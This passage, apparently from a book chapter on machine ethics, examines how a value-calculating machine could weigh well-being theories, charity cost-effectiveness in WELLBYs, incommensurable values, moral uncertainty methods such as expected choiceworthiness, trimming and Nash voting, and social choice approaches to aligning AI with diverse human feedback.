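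A builder could find some of these arguments convincing and still not know what to do about the care home. Someone persuaded by the experience machine has a reason to give learning some weight, but the thought experiment doesn't show whether that weight should be 0.5 or 1. The weight matters because bingo wins at 0.5 and the history class wins at 1.

### Do the theories differ in practice?

Some utilitarians think the choice between theories of well-being rarely matters in practice, because pleasure, satisfied desires and the goods on objective lists usually occur together. People also adjust their desires as they find out what feels good. Defenders of this view accept that the theories could have different implications if technology let us engineer people who were blissful and entirely passive.

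People who agree about what is good can still disagree about trade-offs, and a machine that adds up scores needs those trade-offs specified. The choice between charities that save lives and charities that improve them is a good test case, because it involves real money and researchers have published their calculations.

In *The elephant in the bednet*, Plant, McGuire and Dupret (2022) compared three charities for the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that looks for cheap ways to improve well-being. The Against Malaria Foundation provides bednets, which prevent deaths, StrongMinds provides group therapy for depression, and GiveDirectly gives cash to poor families. They measured benefits in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction for one person for one year. They estimated that $1,000 bought 77 WELLBYs through StrongMinds and 8 through GiveDirectly.

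Putting a figure on the nets requires choosing a neutral point, the level of wellbeing at which living is neither good nor bad for someone. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, give the example of a person who would live another 30 years at level 7. Saving that life is worth 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5 and 150 if it is 2.

For the nets, Plant and colleagues estimated that it costs about $3,000 to prevent a death, and that the person saved lives another 50 years on average at a level of 4.95. With N for the neutral point, the result is roughly

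WELLBYs per $1,000 = (4.95 − N) × 50 / 3 + 7

The 7 covers the grief families are spared and the extra income people earn if they had less malaria as children. The nets score about 90 if N is 0, 56 if N is 2, and only about 6 if N is 5, which is less than cash scores. They beat therapy only if N is below about 0.75.

The formula also assumes deprivationism, the view that a death is as bad as the well-being it takes away. Some philosophers instead hold a time-relative interest account, on which the loss counts for less when a person has only weak psychological ties to their future self, as a baby does. With N at 0, this account lowers the score for the nets from 90 to 56 if those ties reach full strength at age 5, or to 41 if they reach it at 25. Followers of Epicurus think death isn't bad for the person who dies, which lowers the score to 7.

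Each view has an awkward consequence. A deprivationist has to name a moment when death starts to be bad, and accept that ending a life before then does no harm. The time-relative account implies that a pregnant woman does little wrong by taking a drug that will cause serious birth defects, because the foetus has only a weak interest in its future. Two hedonists could disagree about which view is right, so agreeing on a theory of well-being would not be enough to settle the comparison.

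The neutral point also seems to depend on the theory of well-being. Dupret and Plant suggest that for a hedonist it should be 5 on a scale of happiness, the point at which a person is neither happy nor unhappy. Someone who thinks well-being is satisfaction with one's life has more reason to let people choose their own neutral point, and people surveyed often put it at around 2 on a scale of satisfaction.

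That doesn't prove that the two theories give different verdicts, because the scales measure different things. Average life satisfaction in Rwanda is around 3 out of 10, yet 90 per cent of Rwandans say they are happy or very happy. Dupret and Plant point out that a life at 2 for satisfaction might well be at 5 for happiness. Suppose therapy produces 40 WELLBYs, a more recent figure, and raises happiness by as many points as satisfaction. With a neutral point of 2 for satisfaction, the nets produce more, at 56 WELLBYs. A hedonist would favour the nets only if the people they save would have an average happiness above about 7. Without knowing that average, we can't tell whether the theories agree here.

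The factual estimates have changed a lot too. In March 2023 GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends the nets, put therapy at only 17 WELLBYs, partly because it thought each other member of a patient's household got 15 per cent of the patient's benefit, where the Happier Lives Institute had assumed 53 per cent. Later that year the institute lowered its household figure to 16 per cent and its total to 30 WELLBYs, and added the nets to its top charities. It raised the total to 40 in a November 2024 update to its *Response to GiveWell’s assessment of StrongMinds* (2023). The Happier Lives Institute (2025) says the total could reach 90 if the cost of treatment falls to $20 a person. The table keeps the 2022 formula for the nets and shows how each estimate changes the switching value.

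| Estimate for therapy | WELLBYs per $1,000 | Nets win if the neutral point is below |
|---|---|---|
| Plant and colleagues, 2022 | 77 | 0.75 |
| GiveWell, March 2023 | 17 | 4.35 |
| Happier Lives Institute, late 2023 | 30 | 3.57 |
| Happier Lives Institute, November 2024 | 40 | 2.97 |
| Happier Lives Institute, if treatment costs $20 | 90 | About 0, where they tie |

On GiveWell's figure, the nets are the better choice on most views of the neutral point, if deprivationists are right about how death is bad for the person who dies. GiveWell assumed deprivationism and a neutral point of 0.5, which strongly favours the nets. On the institute's figure of 40, the switching value is close to 2.82, the average of the eight survey estimates of the neutral point that Dupret and Plant collected, some of them unpublished. The choice between the charities then depends heavily on philosophical assumptions.

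GiveWell also checked the result against moral intuition. The institute's original estimates implied that treating about 20 people for depression does as much good as preventing a child's death, which GiveWell found unintuitive. GiveWell's own estimates put the number at 137 people. An intuition like this could be evidence that the estimate for therapy is too high or that the neutral point is in the wrong place, but it doesn't show which.

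New facts might remove some of the disagreement. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) applied assumptions from one of the Happier Lives Institute's newer studies to bednets. On those assumptions, bednets improve lives enough, apart from saving them, to be in the same range as the institute's top charities. If that is right, even an Epicurean might fund bednets. In its reply, the institute says it is too early to conclude this, because the evidence on income comes from two studies of mid-twentieth-century DDT campaigns in the United States and India, and nobody has measured the effect on well-being directly.

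The case for convergence is stronger when every option improves lives and none extends them. Raising someone's well-being from 4 to 5 for a year is worth one WELLBY wherever the neutral point is. The Happier Lives Institute's *living review of wellby cost effectiveness analyses* compares 24 charities of this kind and excludes those that mainly save lives because of the philosophical complications. Therapy scores 40 and cash 7.6, a difference large enough that therapy would still rank higher under many different views of well-being. Even so, the institute has said that cash might suit donors who particularly value autonomy.

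### Letting people decide for themselves

If philosophers can't agree on what is good for people, perhaps a machine should let the people concerned decide. John Harsanyi defended this idea as a principle of preference autonomy, according to which the only test of what is good for someone is what that person wants. R. M. Hare reached a similar position by asking us to imagine ourselves in the place of everyone affected, with their preferences, and to choose as if we had to live through all of their lives. On either view, the care home should find out which event the residents want, without having to decide how much learning is worth.

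Harsanyi and Hare both meant informed preferences, not whatever people happen to want at the moment. Harsanyi counted the preferences a person would have with all the relevant facts, after careful reasoning and in a calm state of mind. He also left out preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Hare required preferences to survive exposure to logic and the facts.

The usual objection to deferring to people's own judgments about what is good for them is that this is one more theory of value. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* uses "subjectivism" for the view that you decide what makes your life go well, and treats it as a rival to hedonism. In one of its cases, a struggling artist is poor and miserable but judges that her life goes better as a painter than it would as an accountant. A hedonist thinks she would be better off as an accountant, while a subjectivist accepts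 her judgment. A machine that defers to her therefore relies on subjectivism.

People also change their minds about their own lives. In another case from the working paper, a man enjoys his hard-partying student days and is very satisfied with them at the time. In old age he turns puritanical and concludes that his life was going badly then. A program that defers to him has to choose between the student's view and the old man's, and none of his preferences can settle that choice. Harsanyi's exclusions raise a similar problem. Malice may survive any amount of calm reflection, so the reason for ignoring it has to come from a moral view rather than from what the malicious person wants.

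Even when the right people are available, their answer can depend on which question they are asked. In a pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute, people in the UK placed the neutral point at 1.26 when asked at what level life is no longer worth living, and at 5.30 when asked where the balance lay between satisfied and dissatisfied. The formula for the bednets gives about 68 WELLBYs per $1,000 with the first answer and about 1 with the second. In another survey, 70 people in Ghana and Kenya were asked at what point on the ladder life is worse than dying, and their answers gave a neutral point of 0.56. There is a good case for listening to them, since their lives are much more like the lives the nets save than British respondents' lives are. But the survey was small, and its wording probably favoured a low number.

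*Life satisfaction and its discontents* mentions a better defence of deference in passing. We might owe it to people to respect their views about their own lives even if we sincerely believed they would be better off if we didn't. A machine could then let the artist go on painting without taking a view on whether painting is good for her. This avoids choosing a theory of well-being but requires a moral rule about who gets to decide. It also works best for choices that affect one person. If some residents want bingo and others want history, the home has to weigh their preferences against each other, and it can't work out how to do that just by respecting each resident's authority over their own life.

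### Choosing an option that nothing beats

Sen suggested a way to use values without fixing exact weights. He asked whether the total welfare of Rome fell when Nero burned it. We have no precise way to compare Nero's pleasure with everyone else's losses, but only an absurdly large weight on his pleasure would make the fire an improvement. If the total falls under every weighting that anyone could take seriously, we can say that it fell.

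The same method works for the care home. Let w be the worth of a unit of learning compared with a unit of pleasure, so that each event totals

pleasure + w × learning

Suppose the staff can't agree on the weight w, but all think it is between 0.5 and 1. One event beats another if its total is higher at every weight in that range. The totals change at a steady rate as w rises, so it is enough to check 0.5 and 1.

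| Event | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bingo | 9.5 | 10 |
| Quiz | 8.5 | 11 |
| History class | 8 | 12 |
| Lecture | 5.5 | 10 |

The history class scores higher than the lecture at both 0.5 and 1, even though people would learn slightly more from the lecture. Bingo scores higher than the history class at 0.5 but lower at 1, so neither is better overall. The same is true of every other pair that doesn't include the lecture.

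No event is best, so a program that looks for the best one finds nothing. Sen proposed looking instead for a maximal option, one that no available alternative beats. Bingo, the quiz and the history class are all maximal here, so the home may choose any of them, and only the lecture is forbidden. Sen illustrated this with the old story of the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better. Eating from either haystack would have been better than starving.

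One option beats another when its total is higher at every weight. If x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z, so the comparisons can't form a cycle the way they did when a machine treated small differences in risk as ties. A finite list of options therefore always has at least one that no other option beats.

The verdict now depends on the range of weights, as it previously depended on the exact weight. If the staff narrowed the range to between 0.5 and 0.7, bingo would beat every other option throughout it, and the home would have to choose bingo. At 0.7, bingo would beat the history class by 9.7 to 9.6, and the two would tie at 5/7, or about 0.71. Staff who are unsure about the weight will probably be just as unsure about where the range should end.

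### Parity and vagueness

Philosophers disagree about how two options are related when neither is better. If neither a history class nor bingo is better, they still aren't exactly equal, because a slightly better class wouldn't be better than bingo either. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In one of her arguments, she compares Mozart with a sculptor so bad that Mozart is clearly the greater artist. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the one before, that ends with Michelangelo. She thinks a small improvement can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, she concludes that they are on a par.

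Critics answer that an argument like this can also prove that nobody is ever bald, because one hair never makes the difference. John Broome thinks the explanation is vagueness. On his view, "better than" has no sharp boundary, like "bald", so there are many acceptable ways to make it precise, and each one ranks all the options.

This changes a verdict at the care home. The quiz beats bingo only when w is above 0.75, and beats the history class only when w is below about 0.67, so at every weight at least one of them is better than the quiz. Sen's rule still lets the home choose the quiz, since neither alternative beats it at every weight. But if the weight is merely vague, the quiz is not the best event on any way of making it precise, and a consequentialist who insists on the best has a reason to rule it out. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule that also excludes the quiz,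 because it accepts an option only if that option is best on at least one acceptable weighting. In the insulin case, waiting an hour and then stealing would fail Levi's rule for the same reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to doubt that all such gaps come from having more than one value. One is that some comparisons across values are easy. Rodin may be neither a better nor a worse artist than Mozart, but he is certainly a better artist than Salieri, although Salieri was the better composer. A range of weights can explain this. Suppose Rodin scores 10 for sculpture, Mozart 10 for music and Salieri 4 for music, and a point for music is worth between half a point and two points for sculpture. In sculpture points, Mozart then scores between 5 and 20 and Salieri between 2 and 8. Rodin's 10 is inside Mozart's range, so neither ranks above the other, but it is higher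 than anything in Salieri's range.

The other reason is that even a single value can leave some outcomes unranked. On one reading of Mill, happiness is the only value, but there may be no fact about whether slightly more of the higher pleasures makes someone happier than a lot more of the lower ones. So a builder who chose hedonism to get a complete ranking, as Sidgwick's argument about a common measure might suggest, could find that it doesn't supply one.

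Some claims about incommensurable values can't be represented by a range of weights. Someone might think it wrong to kill one person to save one other, but permissible to kill one to save some larger number. The value of a life then depends on whether you are "buying" or "selling", as the Stanford Encyclopedia puts it. If a life counts as 3 when you take it and 1 when you save it, killing one to save two is wrong and killing one to save four is right. A machine would need two values for the same life and a way to determine which one applied.

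Those who think all values are comparable object that practical wisdom means making the right choice in complicated cases, which seems impossible if the options can't be ranked. One answer is that the home can pick either bingo or the history class without making a mistake, and that wisdom means avoiding the lecture. A more practical worry is that a series of permitted choices can end badly. The home could swap its history class for bingo, and next year swap bingo for a worse history class that scores 4 and 7. Bingo doesn't beat that class either, since it loses by 10 to 11 when w is 1. Both swaps are permitted, but together they leave the home with less learning and no more pleasure. A program can prevent this by recording what it has given up and refusing anything worse, but it then has to treat the same two options differently depending on its earlier choices.

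### The standard and the method

Bentham said that people need not go through his calculus before every moral judgement, which makes all of these problems less urgent. Later utilitarians developed this remark into a distinction between a criterion of rightness (what makes an act right) and a decision procedure (how someone decides what to do). Greatest well-being can be the criterion even if people do better by following ordinary rules, such as keeping promises and not lying.

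Following a rule also helps when people disagree about value. Keeping promises tends to have good results whether we count pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of goods, so someone who follows that rule rarely needs to know how much a unit of learning is worth. Even if nobody knows how to weigh different goods, it doesn't follow that utilitarians can't decide what to do.

The usual form of this defence doesn't work for JEREMY, because JEREMY calculates every time and so always needs the weights. Its builders could appeal to the rest of Bentham's remark, which people quote less often and which seems to support building the machine. He added that the calculus may always be kept in view, and that the nearer people come to it, the more exact their judgements will be.

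Hare drew the distinction by imagining an archangel with superhuman powers of thought, complete knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could work out the best act in every case. The rest of us, who lack time and information and tend to favour ourselves, mostly need simple principles. A computer has the archangel's speed at arithmetic and doesn't get tired, but it lacks the archangel's knowledge. Bingo is worth 9 in the care home's program only because someone typed in that number, and calculating quickly doesn't help if the number is wrong.

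A builder can still defend calculation as a method if it leads to better outcomes than the alternatives, as it quite plausibly does for matching kidneys. But a machine that is usually right can lead to worse outcomes overall. Suppose a calculating machine makes 1,000 decisions. In 990 of them it does 1 point better than a simple rule would, and in the other 10, where a score was badly wrong, it does 150 points worse. It ends up 510 points behind, so an act utilitarian should install the simple rule. If the machine did only 90 points worse in each of those 10 decisions, it would finish 90 points ahead.

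Those points also have to come from a theory of value, and ideally not just from the machine's own scores. JEREMY serves three people hot tea before it fetches one person's painkillers, because agony can't score below −2 on its scale. If its builders tested it on the same scale, they would record that decision as a success.

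## Deciding with several theories of value at once

Suppose the care home's manager has a credence of 0.6 in hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself, and 0.4 in the view that a unit of learning is worth as much as a unit of pleasure. Bingo is better according to hedonism, and the history class is better according to the other view. The manager has to decide which to book without being sure which view is right.

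The best-known proposal treats doubt about values like doubt about the weather. Each theory gives every option a score, called its choiceworthiness, for how strongly the theory favours it. The machine multiplies each score by its credence in the theory and adds up the results:

expected choiceworthiness of an option = Σ (credence in a theory × that theory's score for the option)

The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend this rule in their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*, for theories whose scores are comparable.

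| Event | Score if only pleasure counts | Score if learning counts equally | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingo | 9 | 10 | 9.4 |
| Quiz | 6 | 11 | 8.0 |
| History class | 4 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Lecture | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |

So the manager should book bingo. A manager who was certain that a unit of learning was worth 0.4 units of pleasure would get the same last column, because the credence in learning acts here as an exchange rate. Bingo remains the best choice until that credence passes about 0.71.

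### Comparing units between theories

The sum works in the care home case because both theories measure value in units of pleasure. Many rival theories have no common unit. Suppose a machine has a credence of 0.9 in a theory that ranks telling the truth 1 point above lying, and 0.1 in a theory that ranks lying 20 points above telling the truth. The machine lies, because the weighted value is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for lying and only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for telling the truth. But dividing all of the second theory's values by 20 would shrink its gap to 1 without changing how it ranks options or gambles. The machine would then tell the truth, by 0.9 to 0.1.

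This is the problem of Ann's and Bob's concert tickets again, with theories in place of people. One common answer is variance normalisation, which gives every theory's scores the same spread:

normalised score = (score − average score of the options) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how far the scores typically lie from their average. With only two options, the normalised scores are always 1 and −1, unless the theory scores both options equally. The theory with the higher credence therefore always determines the choice, whether five people or five million are in the trolley's path.

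Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, avoid this by averaging the variance over the situations a machine is likely to face. They use a trolley case in which X people stand on the main track and one on the side track. Under utilitarianism, throwing the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under a theory that counts only the harm the agent causes, throwing the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0.

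Suppose X is equally likely to be 2 or 10. The standard deviation, taken from the average variance, is about 3.2 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for the other theory. Utilitarianism's normalised preference for switching is then 0.3 when two people are in danger and 2.8 when ten are, while the other theory's normalised preference for doing nothing is 2 in both cases. At equal credences the machine switches for ten people but not for two, which seems sensible. But the verdict on one case also depends on which other cases the builder expected. If X were equally likely to be 10 or 100, the preference for saving the ten would fall to about 0.26, and the machine would let them die.

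Ecoffet and Lehman also mention using people's judgements to find a common scale for the theories. If someone has a credence of 0.9 in one theory and 0.1 in another, and can't decide between telling the truth and lying, that person is in effect treating the difference in value between the two acts as nine times as large under the less likely theory. This resembles the gamble method for measuring utility, and it requires someone whose judgement about such cases can be trusted.

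### Fanaticism

Even when theories share a common scale, one that assigns enormous scores can outweigh the others. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. Someone has collapsed in the right-hand room. The left-hand room is shut, and there is an even chance that its four residents are inside. Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot would save two people on average, so it scores going left at −1 and going right at −2. A theory with a very strong duty to rescue anyone in visible danger scores going left at −10,000 and going right at −1,000.

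The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in the duty theory:

left: 0.99 × −1 + 0.01 × −10,000 = −100.99

right: 0.99 × −2 + 0.01 × −1,000 = −11.98

So the robot goes right, and it would do so at any credence in the duty theory above one in 9,001. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choiceworthiness is open to it however little credence a builder gives an extra theory, because some theory with large enough scores would settle the ranking alone.

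Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements. A trimmed mean drops the most extreme scores for each option, up to a chosen share of the credence at each end. If the share is 10 per cent, the duty theory drops out and the robot goes left. A weighted median uses the score with no more than half the credence above it and no more than half below it. The median is never fanatical, but once one theory has a credence above 0.5, the others have no effect. If a machine using the median had a credence of 0.51 in a theory on which an option was slightly better and 0.49 in one on which it was a catastrophe, it would choose that option. Szabo and colleagues think moderate trimming is probably the best compromise.

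Whether the robot makes a mistake by going right depends on what its credences mean. Szabo and colleagues mostly treat a credence as the share of people who support a theory, and on that reading one person in a hundred overrules the other 99. But if the 0.01 is a degree of belief, trimming looks reckless. A firefighter who saw a 1 per cent chance that opening a door would cause an explosion shouldn't ignore that possibility because it is extreme. Someone who would use expected value to decide whether to open the door needs a reason not to use it with moral theories.

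The origin of the −10,000 is a better reason for suspicion. Szabo and colleagues call such figures a numerical proxy for the force of an obligation, and they argue that one cannot simply normalise away the difference in size. But dividing the duty theory's scores by 1,000 would make the robot go left, with a score of −1.09 against −1.99, and no measurement shows which figures are correct.

### The cake-or-death model

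The firefighting robot's credences are fixed. HERA's builders also considered a robot that learns what people value by watching them. Lindner and colleagues use the cake-or-death problem, which Stuart Armstrong devised, in which a robot must either bake a cake or kill three people and doesn't know which is good. It considers four models of value:

| Model | Score for the cake | Score for three deaths | Starting probability |
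|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | −1 | −3 | 0.25 |
| Only cake good | 1 | −3 | 0.25 |
| Only deaths good | −1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Both good | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |

The robot assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and anything else with probability 0.2. It also assumes that they sanction, or express disapproval of, a bad thing with probability 0.8 and anything else with probability 0.2. When it sees someone praise a cake, it multiplies each model's probability by 0.8 if the cake is good under that model and by 0.2 otherwise, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the order of the table, the probabilities become 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. After the robot then sees someone sanction a death, the probabilities become 0.16, 0.64, 0.04 and 0.16.

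Lindner and colleagues define the robot's belief that an action is permissible as the total probability of the models in which a principle permits it. The next table shows these probabilities, with a last row added for the expected values, which follow from the same numbers. Each cell gives the figure for baking, then the figure for killing.

| | At the start | After praise for cake | After a sanction for death |
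|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian principle | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Double effect | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Pareto principle | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.96, 0.36 |
| Expected value | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0 | 0.6, −1.8 |

After the praise, the utilitarian principle still ties the two actions at 0.5, while expected value favours baking by 0.6 to 0. Three deaths always count for more than a cake, so killing scores higher if deaths are good and baking scores higher if they are bad, whether or not cake is good. Praise for cake is no evidence about deaths, so the chance that baking is better stays at 0.5.

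But the praise does affect how much better each action is likely to be. When only cake is good, baking leads by 4 points, and that model now has a probability of 0.4. When both are good, killing leads by only 2 points, also with probability 0.4. The two less likely models have leads of 2 for baking and 4 for killing. The average lead for baking is therefore

0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6

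Belief in permissibility depends only on the chance that an action scores highest, not on the margin. It is therefore less sensitive to the exact scores, but a robot that relied on it after the praise would have no reason to bake rather than kill. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether human utilitarians also find the praise uninformative.

The robot is too easy to persuade. If it then saw two people praise killing, its probability that deaths are good would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.8, the expected value of killing would rise to 1.8, and it would kill. If its starting probability that deaths are good were one in a million instead of one half, it would take eleven people to persuade it, assuming nobody objected. Kim and colleagues' complaint about surveys also applies, since the robot treats what people praise as evidence of what is good.

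### Voting between theories

Ecoffet and Lehman tried a way of combining theories without comparing their scores, which they call Nash voting. A separate learning program represents each theory. Every program gets the same number of votes, even if its theory's scores are doubled, and can cast them for or against any action. The machine multiplies the votes by the credence in each theory. Each program learns by trial and error to cast its votes so as to get the best results by its own theory's scores.

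Ecoffet and Lehman tested this in small grid worlds based on trolley problems. When the machine faced a single choice between two tracks, each theory's program used all its votes, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were in danger. With two such choices in a row, the programs learned to save votes when little was at stake in the first, and the number of people began to affect the decisions.

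Nash voting also failed to compromise. In another test, the machine could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it run on into a larger group. With five people in that group, the scores are:

| Option | Utilitarian score | Score by harm caused |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is not the top-scoring option on either scoring, but it is close to the best on both. Nash voting almost never chose it, because the program with more credence behind it could always secure its own top-scoring option. Adding up normalised scores, which Ecoffet and Lehman call variance voting, chose it when the credences were similar. With these numbers the two columns have the same spread, so normalising does not change the result. Diverting wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is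 between 0.25 and 0.75.

Variance voting has a different weakness. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option to the ordinary trolley case, with scores of −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for harm caused. Neither theory would favour this option, but in many cases adding it changed the verdict from throwing the switch to doing nothing. With five people on the main track, scores normalised within that single choice and no doomsday option, utilitarianism wins with any credence above 0.5. Adding doomsday raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores to about 140, compared with 4.5 for the harm-caused scores. Dividing by these standard deviations reduces the utilitarian 4-point preference for saving the five to 0.03, while the other theory's preference for doing nothing is 0.22, so utilitarianism wins only with a credence above 0.89.

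In this case the machine could delete the doomsday option, since both theories rank it last. Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend that fix to complicated cases. A builder could change the verdict by adding a terrible option that the machine would never choose, so an auditor should check the list for useless options as well as missing ones.

Some weakness of this sort is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that when voters rank three or more options, no voting rule can meet three modest conditions at once. If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule should rank it higher; how the rule ranks two options should not depend on what voters think of a third; and no single voter should always get their way. Variance voting meets the first condition but breaks the second. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting meets the second but breaks the first, though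 they haven't proved it.

### Hypothetical retrospection

In 2023, Kolker and colleagues instead used Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection. For each option, the machine assesses every possible outcome as if it had already chosen that option and the outcome had occurred. An outcome counts against the option if, according to at least one theory, a different option could have ended better and also had better prospects at the time of the choice. A bad outcome therefore doesn't count against an option if no alternative had better prospects under any theory. The machine picks the option least likely to end in an outcome that counts against it.

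The program was tested on an invented case about a university library. A student is revising the night before an exam, and the library's system knows from loan records that everyone else has borrowed a certain book. If the system recommends the book, the student has a 0.54 chance of passing, compared with 0.3 otherwise, but there is a 0.05 chance that the other students find out how the system used their data.

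With a pass scored at 1 and discovery at −1, the program recommends the book. With discovery at −5, it keeps quiet, because the expected score of recommending falls to 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below the 0.3 for keeping quiet. The verdict switches at −4.8, so −5 is only just low enough to reverse it.

They then put discovery aside and added a rule against misusing personal data. Recommending the book breaks the rule in every outcome, so it is always open to criticism. Keeping quiet is open to criticism only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so the program keeps quiet. It would do the same even if passing were worth a million points, because the method never compares the size of a benefit under one theory with the seriousness of a violation under another. This avoids the problem of units, but it also ignores how much is at stake.

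Two years later, Kolker and colleagues extended the method to whole plans and tested it on the fuller version of the lost-insulin case. An absolute ban on stealing failed to stop the theft when the ban had the same priority as Hal's and Carla's well-being. It raised the planner's measure of how open the theft is to criticism only from 0.109 to 0.237. The difference, 0.128, equals the chance that Hal survives two ten-minute steps without insulin and avoids being caught (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). The ban seems to have had so little effect because Hal would usually die or be caught before he could steal anything. That is a strange reason to give a ban less weight, and it didn't apply in the library, where the system would break the rule as soon as it acted.

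The method also gets slow, because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of a plan. The insulin test had only 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues recommend the current program for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny.

### Credences that depend on the context

Expected choiceworthiness and both kinds of voting use the same credence in a theory for every option. In *Accounting for Context*, Jazon Szabo and Sanjay Modgil argue that the credence should be lower where a theory is hard to apply well. Their firefighting robot is now in a hospital in a country under blockade. There is scarce insulin in the left room and an unconscious patient in the right room. By utilitarian standards, saving the insulin is best only if the blockade lasts, which a small robot with little time can't predict reliably.

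The robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty to rescue. For the left room only, it multiplies the credence in utilitarianism by a reliability of 0.1 and then rescales, so the credences become 0.13 and 0.87. A more cautious version instead uses the smaller of the credence and the reliability, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. Under utilitarianism, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0. Under the duty to rescue, they score 0 and 3. The right room wins by 1.2 to 0.2 on the cautious version. It would also win without the adjustment, by 1.2 to 0.6, so this example doesn't show that context changes a verdict.

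The other example does, but in a troubling way. It replaces the duty theory with two-level utilitarianism, which follows good rules where they exist and calculates where they don't. That theory has a rule for rescuing the patient but must calculate about the insulin. Calculation now has a reliability of 0.1 for either room, and the rule has 1.

| | Score for left room | Credence for left room | Score for right room | Credence for right room |
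|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot goes right, although both theories favour the left. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods with context-dependent credences, including expected choiceworthiness, can produce this result. They argue that it isn't necessarily a fault, and compare it with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, women once did better than men within departments at the University of California, Berkeley, but the university admitted a larger share of its male applicants overall because more women applied to departments that rejected most people.

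The comparison with Berkeley seems to count against Szabo and Modgil. People who want to know whether Berkeley treated women unfairly usually trust the departmental figures over the total, and the theories here correspond to the departments. The reversal also depends on the zero point. Subtracting 3 from both two-level scores leaves that theory's preferences unchanged, but the left room then wins by 1 to 0. Szabo and Modgil could reply that their framework assumes meaningful zero points across theories, but that is a strong assumption to make about two columns of invented numbers.

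A builder could deal with the original worry more simply by adjusting the probability that people will need the insulin, because doubt about whether the blockade will last is doubt about a fact. Lowering the credence in utilitarianism makes more sense when a theory's rules don't fit the case, as when a rule against vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance. Szabo and Modgil's evidence so far consists of proofs and imagined cases, and they leave open how people do and should adjust their credences.

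### Collective choice

A builder could also ask the people affected and combine their answers, instead of assigning credences to theories. Companies already do something like this when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training steers the model towards answers the program scores highly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that this treats disagreement as noise around one true set of preferences. They want developers to use social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgements into one decision.

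They expect more accurate answers to factual questions, wider acceptance, and a fairer system that takes account of more people. They also think social choice theory would save developers from repeating known mistakes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that the theory has since helped identify conditions under which training methods provably violate desirable properties of a voting rule.

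The theory doesn't select a voting rule, however. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which fits the care home if the residents rank its three most popular events:

| Residents | Favourite | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bingo | Quiz | History class |
| 4 | Bingo | History class | Quiz |
| 9 | Quiz | History class | Bingo |
| 4 | History class | Bingo | Quiz |
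| 2 | History class | Quiz | Bingo |

The Borda count gives an event 2 points for each resident who ranks it first and 1 point for each who ranks it second. The history class wins with 25 points, ahead of the quiz with 24 and bingo with 20. Instant runoff removes the event with the fewest first-place rankings, which is the history class, and transfers the votes of residents who ranked it first to their second choices. Bingo then beats the quiz by 12 votes to 11.

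A rule called ranked pairs compares the events two at a time. Bingo beats the quiz by 12 to 11, the quiz beats the history class by 13 to 10, and the history class beats bingo by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest result, bingo's win over the quiz, and the quiz wins. Each event has won once, although nobody's preferences have changed.

For a weekly event, the home could take turns or draw lots. Conitzer and colleagues suggest something similar for chatbots, which could vary their answers to a controversial question or list several representative ones. That won't help a machine that has to make a single irreversible choice.

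Baum and Slavkovik argue that collective choice only shifts the moral decisions to the design of the procedure. In their example of whether a program should censor a war photograph, the designers could disagree about how to weigh the photograph's historical importance against the dignity of the naked child it shows. If they settle the disagreement by a vote, they still have to decide who may vote, what to ask, how to weight the answers, and which voting rule to use.

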